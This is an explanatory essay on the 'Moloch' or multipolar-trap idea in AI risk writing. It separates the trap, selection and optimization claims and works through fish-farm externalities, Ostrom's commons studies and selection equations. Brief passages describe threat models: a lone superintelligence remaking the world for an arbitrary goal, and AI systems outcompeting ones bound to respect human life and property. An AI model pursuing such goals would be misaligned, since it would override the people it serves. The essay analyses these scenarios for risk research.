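# Competition as optimization without an optimizer in arguments about AI risk

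## The claim and where it came from

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often say that competition optimizes for competitiveness at the expense of what people value, although nobody intends the result. They argue that when firms, states or AI laboratories compete closely enough, whoever spends money or time on anything besides competing, such as decent wages or safety tests, loses ground to rivals who don't. One by one the competitors drop these things, and they end up in about the same positions relative to each other, but without what they gave up. People call this a race to the bottom, or a multipolar trap, in which each of several independent actors makes its own best move, all end up worse off, and none can escape alone. Many call it Moloch, after Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Some go further and describe capitalism as a slow AI that already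 exists and has the wrong goal.

The idea that competition is optimization without an optimizer conflates three claims that need different evidence. The trap claim is that competitors get stuck in outcomes that none of them wants. The selection claim is that competition removes actors who hold on to values that put them at a disadvantage. The optimization claim is that the process as a whole optimizes for something, roughly as a program does when it searches for the shortest delivery route. Traps and selection can occur separately. Two petrol stations can be trapped in undercutting each other for thirty years, to both owners' regret, without either one closing. Selection caneliminate a street's late-rising bakers even if none of them ever faced a dilemma. It is a separate and harder question whether the petrol stations or the bakers, taken together, are optimizing for anything.

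### The basic concepts

In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. British drivers, for example, don't mind driving on the left, and each keeps doing so because switching sides alone would risk a head-on collision.

An outcome is worse for everyone when all the people involved would prefer another outcome that they could reach together. At a concert, the front row stands up to see better, the row behind has to stand to see at all, and soon the whole hall is standing, with sore legs and the same view as before. They would all rather sit, but they are trapped because anyone who sits down alone sees only people's backs, which makes standing an equilibrium as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, sums up Alexander's examples in these terms, as "bad equilibria".

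Selection is the change in a population that occurs because some variants survive, grow or are copied more than others. On the street of bakers described earlier, those who get up at three have bread ready for the commuters, and those who sleep until six gradually go out of business. After ten years only early risers remain, although no baker changed her habits. Unlike the concert-goers, the bakers didn't have to reason about each other's choices, and selection works on bacteria because it doesn't require such reasoning.

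An objective function gives every option a score, and optimizing means looking for, or moving toward, options that score higher. The step count on a fitness tracker can become an objective function. A man who took up walking for his health may end up pacing the kitchen at eleven at night to reach ten thousand steps. The philosopher Nguyen uses the Fitbit as an example of what he calls value capture, in which people adopt simplified versions of their values from their surroundings and those versions take over their reasoning. The objective is much harder to locate in competition than in this example, where the tracker displays it and the walker eventually adopts it.

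That difficulty is the reason for distinguishing an optimizing system from an optimizer. An optimizing system, in the AI researcher Alex Flint's sense, moves to a small set of target states from many starting points, even when something disturbs it. A marble in a bowl is an example, since it comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point, even after a nudge. An optimizer is a distinct part of a system that searches for options that score well on an objective it represents. A car's navigation software is one, since it holds a map, compares routes and picks the fastest. The two behave differently when something gets in the way. If a road closes, the software finds another, even one that leads away from the destination at first. If the bowl has a ridge inside, the marble stops behind it, short of the lowest point, because no part of the marble or the bowl represents "lowest". Anyone who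 calls competition an optimizer should explain which of these it resembles.

### *Meditations on Moloch*

Alexander, a psychiatrist, published the essay on his blog Slate Star Codex on July 30, 2014. He begins with the second part of *Howl*, Allen Ginsberg's 1955 poem, which asks what sphinx of cement and aluminum broke open people's skulls and ate their brains. Ginsberg's answer is Moloch, a god to whom worshippers in the Bible sacrifice children. The linguist Mark Liberman (2025), in *"Moloch's bargain"?*, counts the name 39 times in that part of the poem and adds that Ginsberg got the idea from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. Liberman looked into the name because two computer scientists, Batu El and James Zou, had just used it in the title of a paper on language models that compete for audiences. He found Alexander's essay through the paper's bibliography, and the essay led him to Ginsberg's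 poem.

The poem leads Alexander to ask who keeps the system going if everyone hates it. He imagines a country with two rules. Every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Everyone expects the others to enforce the rules, so everyone complies. The system needs neither a dictator nor competition to continue, even though the essay is about competition.

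Fourteen examples follow. Ten involve intense competition, including fish farmers who pollute a shared lake, sweatshops, arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes to attract business. In the other four (education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress), something limits the competition, and the result is waste that nobody inside the system can stop.

Alexander draws a general principle from these. In some competition for X, competitors get a chance to sacrifice another value for more X. Those who take it prosper and those who refuse die out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position but worse off in absolute terms. The process then repeats with the next value until nothing tradable is left. This principle contains all three claims. The dying out is selection, and the loss of absolute position is the trap. The optimization claim is in his phrase for the setting,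 "some competition optimizing for X", and he gives no separate argument for it.

His examples don't all fit the formula. Cancer cells outgrow their neighbours without choosing anything, so cancer involves selection but no dilemma. Countries in an arms race do choose, and usually they all survive, so the dilemma explains the outcome and selection doesn't. Members of Congress who put their own districts ahead of the nation tend to keep their seats, so the outcome may not be worse for every competitor, and the harm falls largely on the public. Because the examples work differently, a reader who finds the arms race convincing has learned little about whether markets eliminate kindness.

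The step from trade-off to decline also has a gap. Suppose that values and competitiveness do trade off, so that past some point nobody can have more of one without less of the other. A commenter on *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this alone does not determine which way the world will move. It could drift toward competitiveness, toward what people value, or back and forth. Predicting a drift in one direction requires another premise, for instance that self-interest is more common than altruism, or that selection favours the competitive.

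Alexander lists four things that have protected values so far: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and markets and elections that partly reward serving people. He expects technology to weaken these protections and create many more opportunities to trade values away. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably for as long as it needs them, but that reason disappears once a robot picks coffee more cheaply. He sees two possible endings. In one, human minds running as software copy and edit themselves in a competition that eliminates art, love, and perhaps consciousness. In the other, which he calls the ultimate trap, a single superintelligent machine remakes everything in pursuit of some arbitrary goal.

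The second ending is a stretch as an example of a multipolar trap, because its machine has no rivals. A race among its builders might explain only why the machine exists. His remedy is also a single power, a "Gardener" who optimizes for human values and whom no competitor can undercut. On his own account, then, a lone optimizer should be judged by its goal, and the problem with unchecked competition is that it has no goal anyone could set.

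Alexander did not believe that Moloch was an agent, if an agent is a system whose behaviour is well predicted by assuming that it pursues a goal and would act differently if other actions served that goal better. He writes that nobody takes the demon literally, but he finds it useful to think of the system as an agent. Doing so "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent", because one looks for whoever wants the electric shocks and finds nobody.

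Alexander also uses a calmer image for the same idea, a river. People's incentives can be used to predict what institutions they will build, just as the terrain can be used to predict where water will flow. Nobody decided that civilization needed Las Vegas. Alexander traces it to a quirk in the brain's reward circuits, some economics and some uneven regulation, with entrepreneurs building what those conditions favored. Like the marble, the river follows the shape of the ground, so digging a canal changes its course.

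Later, the essay departs from its disclaimer. He calls competition and optimization "blind idiotic processes" and writes in the same sentence that they "fully intend" to leave humanity nothing. He also predicts that capitalism and democracy will figure out ways around their dependence on human values. Much of this is rhetoric, in an essay that ends with gods at war, but the prediction is a forecast, and the river comparison doesn't support it. It may still come true, because the people who run firms and campaigns do search for ways around obstacles, but their searching would imply nothing about the system as a whole.

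### Earlier versions

Most of the parts were older. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described futures that grow steadily richer and more complex while everything worth caring about disappears from them. In one, minds running on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until nothing conscious remains. In another, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery. He argued that nobody has good grounds for confidence that this won't happen, though he did not claim that it would. If selection does run that way, he argued, only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could redirect it. Any smaller power that spent resources protecting its values would fall behind powers that did not. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, argued more broadly that such an order could solve coordination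 problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Alexander quotes repeatedly, discusses "multipolar" outcomes, in which several powers share the world after machines overtake people.

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) argued that whether our descendants plunder their surroundings or barely disturb them depends on how strongly they coordinate, because without coordination selection determines the outcome. Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* describes the present as a rare period in which people can hold values that don't help them survive or reproduce. He expects distant descendants to live near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it, but still to be "basically happy". Alexander borrows the phrase "dream time" and agrees with Hanson about the mechanism, but treats what comes afterward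 as a nightmare. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, applied the selection claim to machines, arguing that AI systems with no duty to respect human life and property might outcompete those that have one.

The philosopher Nick Land used the name "Gnon", a reversed abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God", for the natural order that punishes societies for ignoring it, and he recommended obeying it. Alexander answered that obedience helps only briefly at best, because a process indifferent to human values will not keep rewarding those who submit to it.

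### Structural risk

Political scientists have described much of this without the demon. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) start from the habit of sorting the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to the person or system at fault. Structural risk comes from the incentives and relations among actors, not from one actor's malice or one system's malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest testing for it by asking whether a change in one person's or organisation's behaviour would change the level of risk. Often the level would hardly change. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

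Technology can raise the risk of disaster even when it works exactly as its makers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all. Historians still argue about how much this contributed to the war. Their example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and any war that followed might not involve AI at all.

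Incentives also shape how people build AI. In early 2018 an Uber test car killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers had feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

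The case is persuasive, though it does not quite pass the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose, since one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on would probably have saved that life. The structure explains why such decisions are likely across an industry under pressure, but a single crash is weak evidence for that. The case also shows why structural risk need not mean that everyone is innocent. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah takes "structural" to mean that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not need a definition that strict. The engineers may well deserve blame, but their replacements would still face the same pressure.

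Structural risk is a more modest idea than Moloch. It does not require an objective function, steady movement toward a worse state, or a loss for every competitor. Like the trap claim, it implies in practice that changing one actor is often useless and that many have to change together. Within a country, regulators and courts can bring this about if they have the money and the competence. No authority stands above countries, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer as cases where states acted together, at least for a while.

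## How multipolar traps reduce to known economic failures

Treaties like these work by changing what a state gains from acting alone. Economists had studied that remedy, and the problems it solves, for decades before anyone called those problems Moloch, and most of Alexander's fourteen examples are textbook economic problems. He gives numbers for one of them, which he calls the core of his objection to libertarianism, so its mechanism is easy to check.

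### The fish farms

The story comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, an older essay that Alexander reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2017. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake. In clean water, each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly earnings, including its own, by $1. When all thousand farms dump waste, none of them earns anything. Someone then invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. Every farm installs one and earns $700 a month.

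One farmer, Steve, gets tired of paying for his filter and disconnects it. He now earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The others notice and start disconnecting theirs. Once four hundred have done so, Steve earns only $600, less than when everybody filtered, and the remaining filter users earn $300. Steve then persuades every farmer except Mike to sign a Filter Pact. Mike earns $999, and the pact collapses the same way the first arrangement did.

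Let *k* be the number of farms without filters. An unfiltered farm earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month and a filtered one 700 − *k*. A farmer who disconnects saves $300 but adds one to *k*, which costs him a dollar, so he gains $299. He gains exactly that much whether the other 999 farms are all clean or all dirty, so he has no need to guess what they will do. The profits of the whole lake add up to:

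*k*(1,000 − *k*) + (1,000 − *k*)(700 − *k*) = 700(1,000 − *k*)

When every farm filters, joint profit is $700,000 a month. Each farm that stops filtering reduces this by $700, because its owner gains $299 while his neighbours lose a total of $999. If every farm stops, joint profit falls to zero.

As long as fewer than 300 farms dump waste, those farms earn more than the $700 they would get if everyone filtered, and only the farms that filter are worse off. Once more than 300 dump waste, every farm is worse off. Past 700, the farms that still filter lose money every month, and a farmer who keeps filtering on principle may go bankrupt. At that point, filtering declines through selection as well as through the incentives of the dilemma.

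A fine of more than $299 a month for running without a filter makes filtering the better choice for each farmer. At $300, a farmer who disconnects the filter ends up a dollar worse off, so everyone filters and nobody pays the fine. In Alexander's version, Steve declares himself King of the Lake and threatens force against anyone who doesn't filter.

With two players instead of a thousand, this is the prisoner's dilemma, the first item on Alexander's list. Two suspects in separate cells each get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

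The analysis so far covers a single month, but the farmers face the same choice every month. Suppose each farmer filters as long as everyone filtered the month before, and all of them stop for good once anyone cheats. A cheat then gains $299 once and loses $700 in every later month. If a dollar next month is worth at least 299/999 of a dollar now, or about 30 cents, cheating doesn't pay, and almost any farmer who expects to stay in business is that patient. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point reply to the essay, relies on this kind of reasoning when it argues that one-off dilemmas are rare and that people mostly cooperate in repeated ones. But universal dumping is still an equilibrium in the repeated game, and the cooperative equilibrium depends on a threat by 999 farmers to ruin themselves over a neighbour who cost them a dollar each, a loss they might not even notice.

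### Externalities and bargaining

The farmers' waste is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. The economist A. C. Pigou compared an activity's yield to the person doing it with its yield to society as a whole. *Externalities*, an entry on Libertarianism.org, explains that people do too much of an activity when the private yield is larger. Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm to others, which on the lake would be $999 a month. The $300 fine is enough only because every filter costs the same. A farmer whose filter cost $500 would pay the fine and keep polluting. Filtering his waste would be worth $1,000 a month to the farmers as a group, and Pigou's tax would make him do it.

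Ronald Coase questioned this remedy. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that harm is reciprocal, because protecting B from A's activity harms A. The question is therefore which of them may harm the other. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and destroy crops. Suppose a fence costs $30 and saves $50 of crops. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he builds the fence. If he doesn't, the farmer pays for it. The law determines who pays, but the fence is built in both cases, provided that the law defines the rights clearly and bargaining costs nothing, according to FindLaw's reference entry on Coase.

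Bargaining is costly on a lake with a thousand owners. If every farm had a right to clean water, a would-be polluter would have to pay 999 neighbours a dollar each to save $299, so he would keep his filter. If every farm had a right to pollute, the neighbours would have to pay him to filter, and 30 cents from each would be enough to buy each of them a dollar's worth of cleaner water. But any one of them could keep his 30 cents, let the other 998 pay and get the same water, so collecting the money creates a dilemma much like the one it was meant to solve. Coase expected difficulties of this sort. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* reports that he rejected costless bargaining as unrealistic and wanted economists to compare real arrangements case by case.

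Nintil proposes a contract to filter the lake that binds nobody until all thousand farmers sign, after which a court fines anyone who breaks it. A farmer can no longer earn $999 by refusing to sign, because one missing signature voids the contract and leaves everybody with nothing. This removes Mike's incentive to free-ride, but it also gives every farmer a veto. Since the others earn nothing without a deal, a stubborn farmer could demand nearly $700 from each of them for his signature. Nintil replies that such payments only change who gets the money, and that the farmers still earn $700,000 in total. That is true if they reach a deal, but they may not, because each of them can hold out for most of the proceeds. A contract that needed only 999 signatures would remove the veto but let one farmer free-ride again, like Mike.

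Alexander concludes in the FAQ that only government, or something that works just like it, can protect a community from externalities without loopholes. The economist David Friedman replies that government doesn't do this either, because people who vote or hold office also respond to incentives that can leave the group worse off. The blog Cognitive Strain reproduced his reply in *David Friedman's Answers to the Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2016). Alexander's later list supports Friedman's point, since it includes both corporate welfare and Congress. A fine may still be right for the lake, but someone also has to examine the incentives of whoever imposes it.

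### Public goods and free riding

A filter on the lake also supplies a public good. The economist Paul Samuelson defined a public good in 1954 as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from people who haven't paid. National defence is the standard example. People tend to supply too little of a public good because each hopes the others will pay, and the usual remedy is to tax everyone and buy it collectively.

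Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that it hampers large groups more than small ones, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows while the cost of contributing doesn't. A million people may therefore do less to advance a common interest than five people would. Olson argued that large organisations succeed by either compelling people to contribute or offering something that only contributors get, such as the insurance a union might offer its members.

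The FAQ applies this to boycotts. Wanda's Widgets has a million customers who each pay $100 a year, and a rival called Wayland sells equally good widgets for $150. Wanda does something appalling that earns her $10 million a year and offends all her customers. A customer who switches to Wayland loses $50 and costs Wanda $100, which she won't notice. The misdeed becomes unprofitable only if more than 100,000 people switch, and anybody who expects that many to switch can stay with Wanda, save $50 and still see her reform. Alexander's remedy is a law, because people can vote for one without guessing how many others will pay extra for widgets.

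### Shared resources

A common-pool resource, in economics, is one that many people can use but that their use depletes, such as a fishery. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, credits Scott Gordon (1954) and Harold Demsetz (1967) with clear accounts of how people overuse such resources. Garrett Hardin's more famous version stressed that the users are trapped. On a pasture open to all, a herdsman who adds a cow gets all of its milk, while every herdsman shares the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows. Alexander's example is the northern cod fishery, where crews expected competitors to take any fish they left, and kept fishing until the stock collapsed.

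Governments can set quotas on a shared resource or divide it among private owners. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, favoured "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" and pointed out that private property can make pollution worse. A factory owner whose land runs to the middle of a stream has trouble seeing why he shouldn't muddy the water flowing past his door. Alexander makes the same point about his lake, where waste would drift from one private parcel to the next.

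Ostrom spent decades studying whether users really are stuck. She and her colleagues reviewed hundreds of existing case studies and found many groups that had organised themselves. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. In Nepal, where the researchers eventually studied 229 irrigation systems, farmer-run systems tended to be in better repair than government-run ones, distribute water more fairly and produce more rice.

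Her laboratory experiments isolated some of the reasons. Eight people repeatedly decided how many tokens to put into a shared resource. Game theory predicted a total of 64, although 36 would have earned the group the most. People who couldn't communicate put in more than 64. When they could talk face to face between rounds, they earned considerably more, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the most they could have.

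The arrangements that lasted in the field shared features that Ostrom called design principles: clear boundaries, rules that suited the place and that most users could help change, monitors who answered to the users, easy ways to settle disputes, and penalties that started low and rose for repeat offenders. About two-thirds of more than a hundred later studies supported these principles. Ostrom found no group that relied on the threat to end all cooperation after one offence, although that threat sustains repeated cooperation in theory.

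Ostrom's evidence undermines the claim that nobody inside such a situation can escape it, and gives a reason for caution about the King of the Lake. In an experiment with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests, people who faced an outside rule with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection took more from the forest than people who had no rule but could talk. With inspections that rare on the lake, a fine would have to exceed $4,784 to deter a farmer who cared only about money. But Ostrom also found that many groups had tried to organise and failed, and that strangers who can't communicate overuse a resource roughly as theory predicts. Organising is much harder for cod crews from several countries, who work out of sight of each other, than for the fish farmers, who can visit each other and look at the filters.

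### Positional arms races

People in a positional arms race compete for rank, whereas a farmer on the lake cares how much he earns, not whether he earns more than Steve. If everyone in the race makes the same sacrifice, the ranking doesn't change. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of ice hockey players who didn't wear helmets. A player without a helmet sees and hears slightly better, but if nobody wears one, neither team has an advantage and every player risks a head injury. Players who choose not to wear helmets could therefore sensibly want a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Robert Frank, another economist, extended the argument to much ordinary spending, such as what families pay for houses near good schools.

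The remedy is a limit that applies to all the competitors at once, such as a rule, a treaty or a tax on the competitive spending. Since everyone gives up the same thing, nobody loses rank. A public good requires nearly the opposite remedy. A government that wants cleaner water might subsidise filters, but subsidising both sides of an arms race would add missiles without giving either side an advantage.

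### The fourteen examples sorted

Several of these descriptions can fit the same case. The lake's capacity to absorb waste is a common-pool resource, clean water is a public good for the farms, and Mike is a free rider who imposes an externality. The following classification of Alexander's examples is therefore approximate.

| Example | Main failure | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Externality between two players | Enforceable promises, repeated play |
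| Dollar auction | Escalation | Staying out, or a binding commitment |
| Fish farms | Externality in a shared lake | Fine, tax or contract |
| Malthusian trap | Selection, plus overuse of a shared food supply | Limits on reproduction that bind every group |
| Capitalism (sweatshops) | Race to the bottom in wages | Labour standards for the whole industry |
| Two-income trap | Positional arms race for houses | School places that don't depend on house prices |
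| Agriculture | Selection among societies | Protection from conquest |
| Arms races | Positional arms race | Treaties with inspections |
| Cancer | Selection among cells | Immune defences, medicine |
| Tax and regulatory competition | Externality between governments | Shared minimum standards |
| Education | Positional arms race for credentials | Hiring on other evidence of ability |
| Science | Coordination failure | A joint change of standards |
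| Corporate welfare | Free riding by taxpayers | Organised opposition, limits on donations |
| Congress | Externality between districts | Budget rules that bind every member |

Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* sorts the same list differently and puts the dollar auction under the prisoner's dilemma. In the auction, a dollar goes to the highest bidder, but the two highest bidders both have to pay. Someone who has bid 90 cents against a rival's 95 will lose 90 cents by stopping, so he bids a dollar in the hope of breaking even. The rival now stands to lose 95 cents, and bids $1.05 to lose only five. Each step is reasonable given the money already at stake, and Alexander imagines people paying $10 for the dollar this way. The auction doesn't quite fit under the prisoner's dilemma, because a bidder who sees the escalation coming can stay out, and a suspect in a cell has no such option. Nintil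 suggests explaining the rules to the room, or opening with one cent and a binding promise to outbid anyone who follows. Nintil also quotes Martin Shubik, who published the auction in 1971, warning that the game is only a limited guide to escalation between countries, because countries can signal and make partial commitments.

The Malthusian trap and cancer are hard to reduce to known economic failures because they result from selection rather than choice. Alexander's rats live well on an island until their numbers reach its limit of ten thousand. A sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food then loses fewer of its young, and after some generations no rat makes art. The rats also deplete the island's nuts, which is an ordinary commons problem, but art can disappear without any rat weighing it against food. Nintil points out that Malthus predicted only that births and deaths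 would balance, and that Alexander added the evolutionary pressure. Nintil adds that a cancer cell able to choose would have good reason to cooperate, because it dies with the body. A fine works by changing someone's decision, and neither case depends on one. Agriculture is a mixed case, because each tribe may have faced a real choice, but in Alexander's account the farmers replaced the tribes that chose not to farm.

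Sweatshops are also an awkward example because low wages push down the price of clothes. Buyers gain some of what the workers lose, so ending the competition would not leave everyone better off. Nintil doubts that there is a dilemma, since the owners may not care much about their workers. If they don't, they would keep wages low even with a guarantee that no rival would undercut them, though a legal minimum wage would still bind them. Whether governments race to the bottom is an empirical question, and Nintil cites studies that found some evidence of it in employment protection but none in air pollution or environmental certification.

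### What the name adds and what it hides

Alexander's list shows a pattern that specialists might miss, because tax lawyers, oncologists and arms negotiators rarely read each other's work. It also includes governments among the competitors. The textbook remedy for an externality is a tax, but nobody can collect one from countries. The term "multipolar trap" also implies that once competitors have given up one value, they will go on to give up the next. The economics of the lake example doesn't support this prediction. Under the formula for joint profit, the farmers lose their profits, and nothing more happens unless a new filter or a new temptation comes along.

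The label "multipolar trap" does more harm when people look for a remedy, because it covers problems that need different ones. In Alexander's country of compulsory electric shocks, people would stop if they expected everyone else to stop. Nintil imagines a family agreeing over dinner that the rule is nonsense, then sounding out friends, until nobody enforces it. Much of science has the same structure in Alexander's account, where researchers would follow stricter methods if everybody else did. Assurance is enough in such cases because nobody gains by breaking the agreement. On the lake, every farmer gains $299 by breaking it, so talk must be backed by monitoring and fines, or at least by concern for the neighbours' good opinion. Calling the race between AI developers a multipolar trap leaves open whether they would stop if they trusted each other to stop, or would cheat anyway.

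The name also draws attention to the competitors and away from everyone else. The two petrol stations undercutting each other are in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits drivers. If the owners escape by agreeing on a price, they have formed a cartel. Nintil, who emphasizes cooperation, defends some cartels, including one among makers of cathode-ray tubes who wanted to shrink a dying industry in an orderly way. Competition authorities usually disagree and deliberately keep the owners in the dilemma, as the prosecutor did with the two suspects by putting them in separate cells.

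## How selection among competitors works

An industry can change without anyone in it deciding anything new. Suppose wages rise and no employer in a trade adjusts his workforce. The firms that happened to use many workers and few machines now have higher costs than the others, so more of them close. After a few years the average firm uses fewer workers per machine, as if each firm had calculated the cheapest mix.

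The example comes from *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), in which the economist Armen Alchian argued that economists could predict what an industry will do without assuming that its firms know what they are doing.

### Variation, survival and imitation

Alchian argued that any action a firm takes could turn out in several ways, so nobody can pick in advance the one that will earn the most, and a manager cannot follow the instruction "maximize profits". But firms still differ, and those that lose money still close. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol supplies then move to a different road, the travellers stranded there set off again, so the pattern of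 traffic changes even though no traveller has changed route.

Long survival is weak evidence of skill because luck can also produce it. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may also have been lucky, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started.

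A firm has to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. It needs to do better than its actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Selection therefore works only on what somebody has tried. If every firm in a trade closes on Sundays, none falls behind the others by doing so, and selection can't remove the custom until one firm opens.

Firms also copy each other. Alchian thought that many business conventions, such as a standard markup on costs, began as imitations of successful firms. Imitators often copy badly, and occasionally a mistake is an improvement that others then copy. Imitators can also copy a trait that didn't cause the success. For example, a shopkeeper may become harsh with his employees because he sees a harsh rival prosper, when the rival's real advantage is that his shop is next to the station.

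### The example of 5 percent against 4 percent

Suppose two groups of firms start with equal amounts of capital. The first group grows by 5 percent a year. The second is just as good at the business but gives its workers generous sick pay, and grows by 4 percent. The replicator equation, which the mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, describes what happens to the groups' shares. In yearly steps, a group with share *x* and growth factor *w* (here 1.05 or 1.04) has this share a year later:

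*x* × *w* / *W*

*W* is the average growth factor of the whole population, weighted by each group's share. A group's share rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly. In the original version, time is continuous and d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*g* − *G*), where *g* is the group's growth rate and *G* is the average.

In the first year *W* is 1.045, and the second group's share falls from 50 percent to 49.76. The ratio between the two groups changes by the same factor every year, so after *t* years the second group's share is:

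1 / (1 + (1.05/1.04)ᵗ)

The second group's share falls to 28 percent after 100 years and 0.8 percent after 500. A small but lasting disadvantage is enough to make a group marginal, which is the strongest point in favour of the selection claim. But the second group also becomes about fifty times larger in the first century. It shrinks only if something limits the total, as the island's food supply did for Alexander's rats.

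The calculation assumes that the cost recurs every year, that growth depends on what the firm has left after paying for the value, and that nobody outside the firm helps pay. The table changes these assumptions.

| Assumption | Second group's share after 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| It grows 4% a year, the first group 5% | 28% | 0.8% |
| It loses a tenth of its capital once, then grows 5% | 47% | 47% |
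| Both groups pay out all their profits and stay the same size | 50% | 50% |
| The first group's owners take more out, so it grows 3% | 72% | 99% |
| Customers cover half the cost, so the second group grows 4.5% | 38% | 8% |

A firm that spends a tenth of its capital on a safer factory never catches up with its competitors, but it doesn't fall further behind. Sick pay costs money every year, so it is exposed to continuing selection in a way the factory isn't, though both might appear on a list of values that competition destroys.

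A firm can earn a lot without growing if it pays its profits out to its owners. These payouts slow growth just as spending on sick pay does, so a firm that offers sick pay can overtake one that doesn't if its owners take out less money. If customers covered the whole cost of the sick pay, firms with and without it would grow at the same rate, and if customers paid more than that, the firms offering it would take over.

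### The Price equation

The replicator equation assumes that firms never change their ways. George Price, a chemist who taught himself population genetics, published an equation in 1970 that drops this assumption. Let *z* be the amount of some trait that a firm has, and *Z* the average across all firms, counting each by its size. Over one year:

*W* Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Δ*Z* is the change in the average. The first term on the right measures selection through the covariance between growth and the trait, which is negative when firms with more of the trait grow more slowly. The second term is the average change inside firms, with faster-growing firms counting for more. It includes imitation, since a firm that copies a rival changes its own trait. It also includes imperfect copying. If a chain's new branches don't quite reproduce the original shop's practices, the difference is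 part of Δ*z*.

To apply this to the two groups, let *z* be 1 for a firm that gives generous sick pay and 0 for one that doesn't. In the first year the selection term is −0.0025, and dividing by *W* gives the drop of 0.24 percentage points found above. Now suppose that each year one in a hundred of the generous firms notices its faster rivals and cuts its sick pay. The second term becomes −0.0052, about twice the size of the selection term. Imitation then accounts for two-thirds of the decline, without any firm having had to close.

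Imitation can also work in the other direction. Suppose instead that each year one in a thousand of the mean firms becomes generous, perhaps because of a new owner or a new union. The generous group's share still falls at first, but it levels off at about 10 percent, where the two terms cancel. If one in two hundred converts each year, the share settles at just over half. Conversions this rare would be easy to overlook, but they determine whether generosity almost disappears or remains common.

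The Price equation is true of any population by definition, so using it to predict that values will disappear requires estimating both its selection term and its transmission term. These estimates may differ considerably between kinds of competitor because software, for instance, can be copied far more exactly than a firm's habits.

### Friedman's argument and Winter's objections

Milton Friedman (1953) used selection to defend the standard assumption that firms maximize profits. Critics had asked businessmen how they made decisions, and the answers didn't sound like maximization. Friedman thought asking them was about as useful as asking people in their eighties to explain their long lives. A firm might act from habit, by chance or for any other reason, but it would gain the resources to expand when it behaved as a well-informed maximizer would, and lose resources when it didn't. Economists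 could therefore treat the surviving firms as if they maximized. This conclusion reassured Friedman, but his argument has the same structure as the claim that horrified Alexander, that competitors who refuse to sacrifice a value die out.

Economists often call this "the Alchian thesis", but Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, points out that Alchian carefully rejected it. In Alchian's account, survivors are better than their rivals but may all be far from the best possible.

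The Price equation shows that Friedman was wrong to include chance. Suppose every firm tosses a coin each January to decide whether to offer generous sick pay that year. The firms that offer it still grow more slowly, so the selection term is still −0.0025. But the next January every firm tosses again and the average returns to one half, so the second term is +0.0025 and cancels the effect of selection every year. Alchian's travellers also chose at random, but each chose once and then stayed on the same road.

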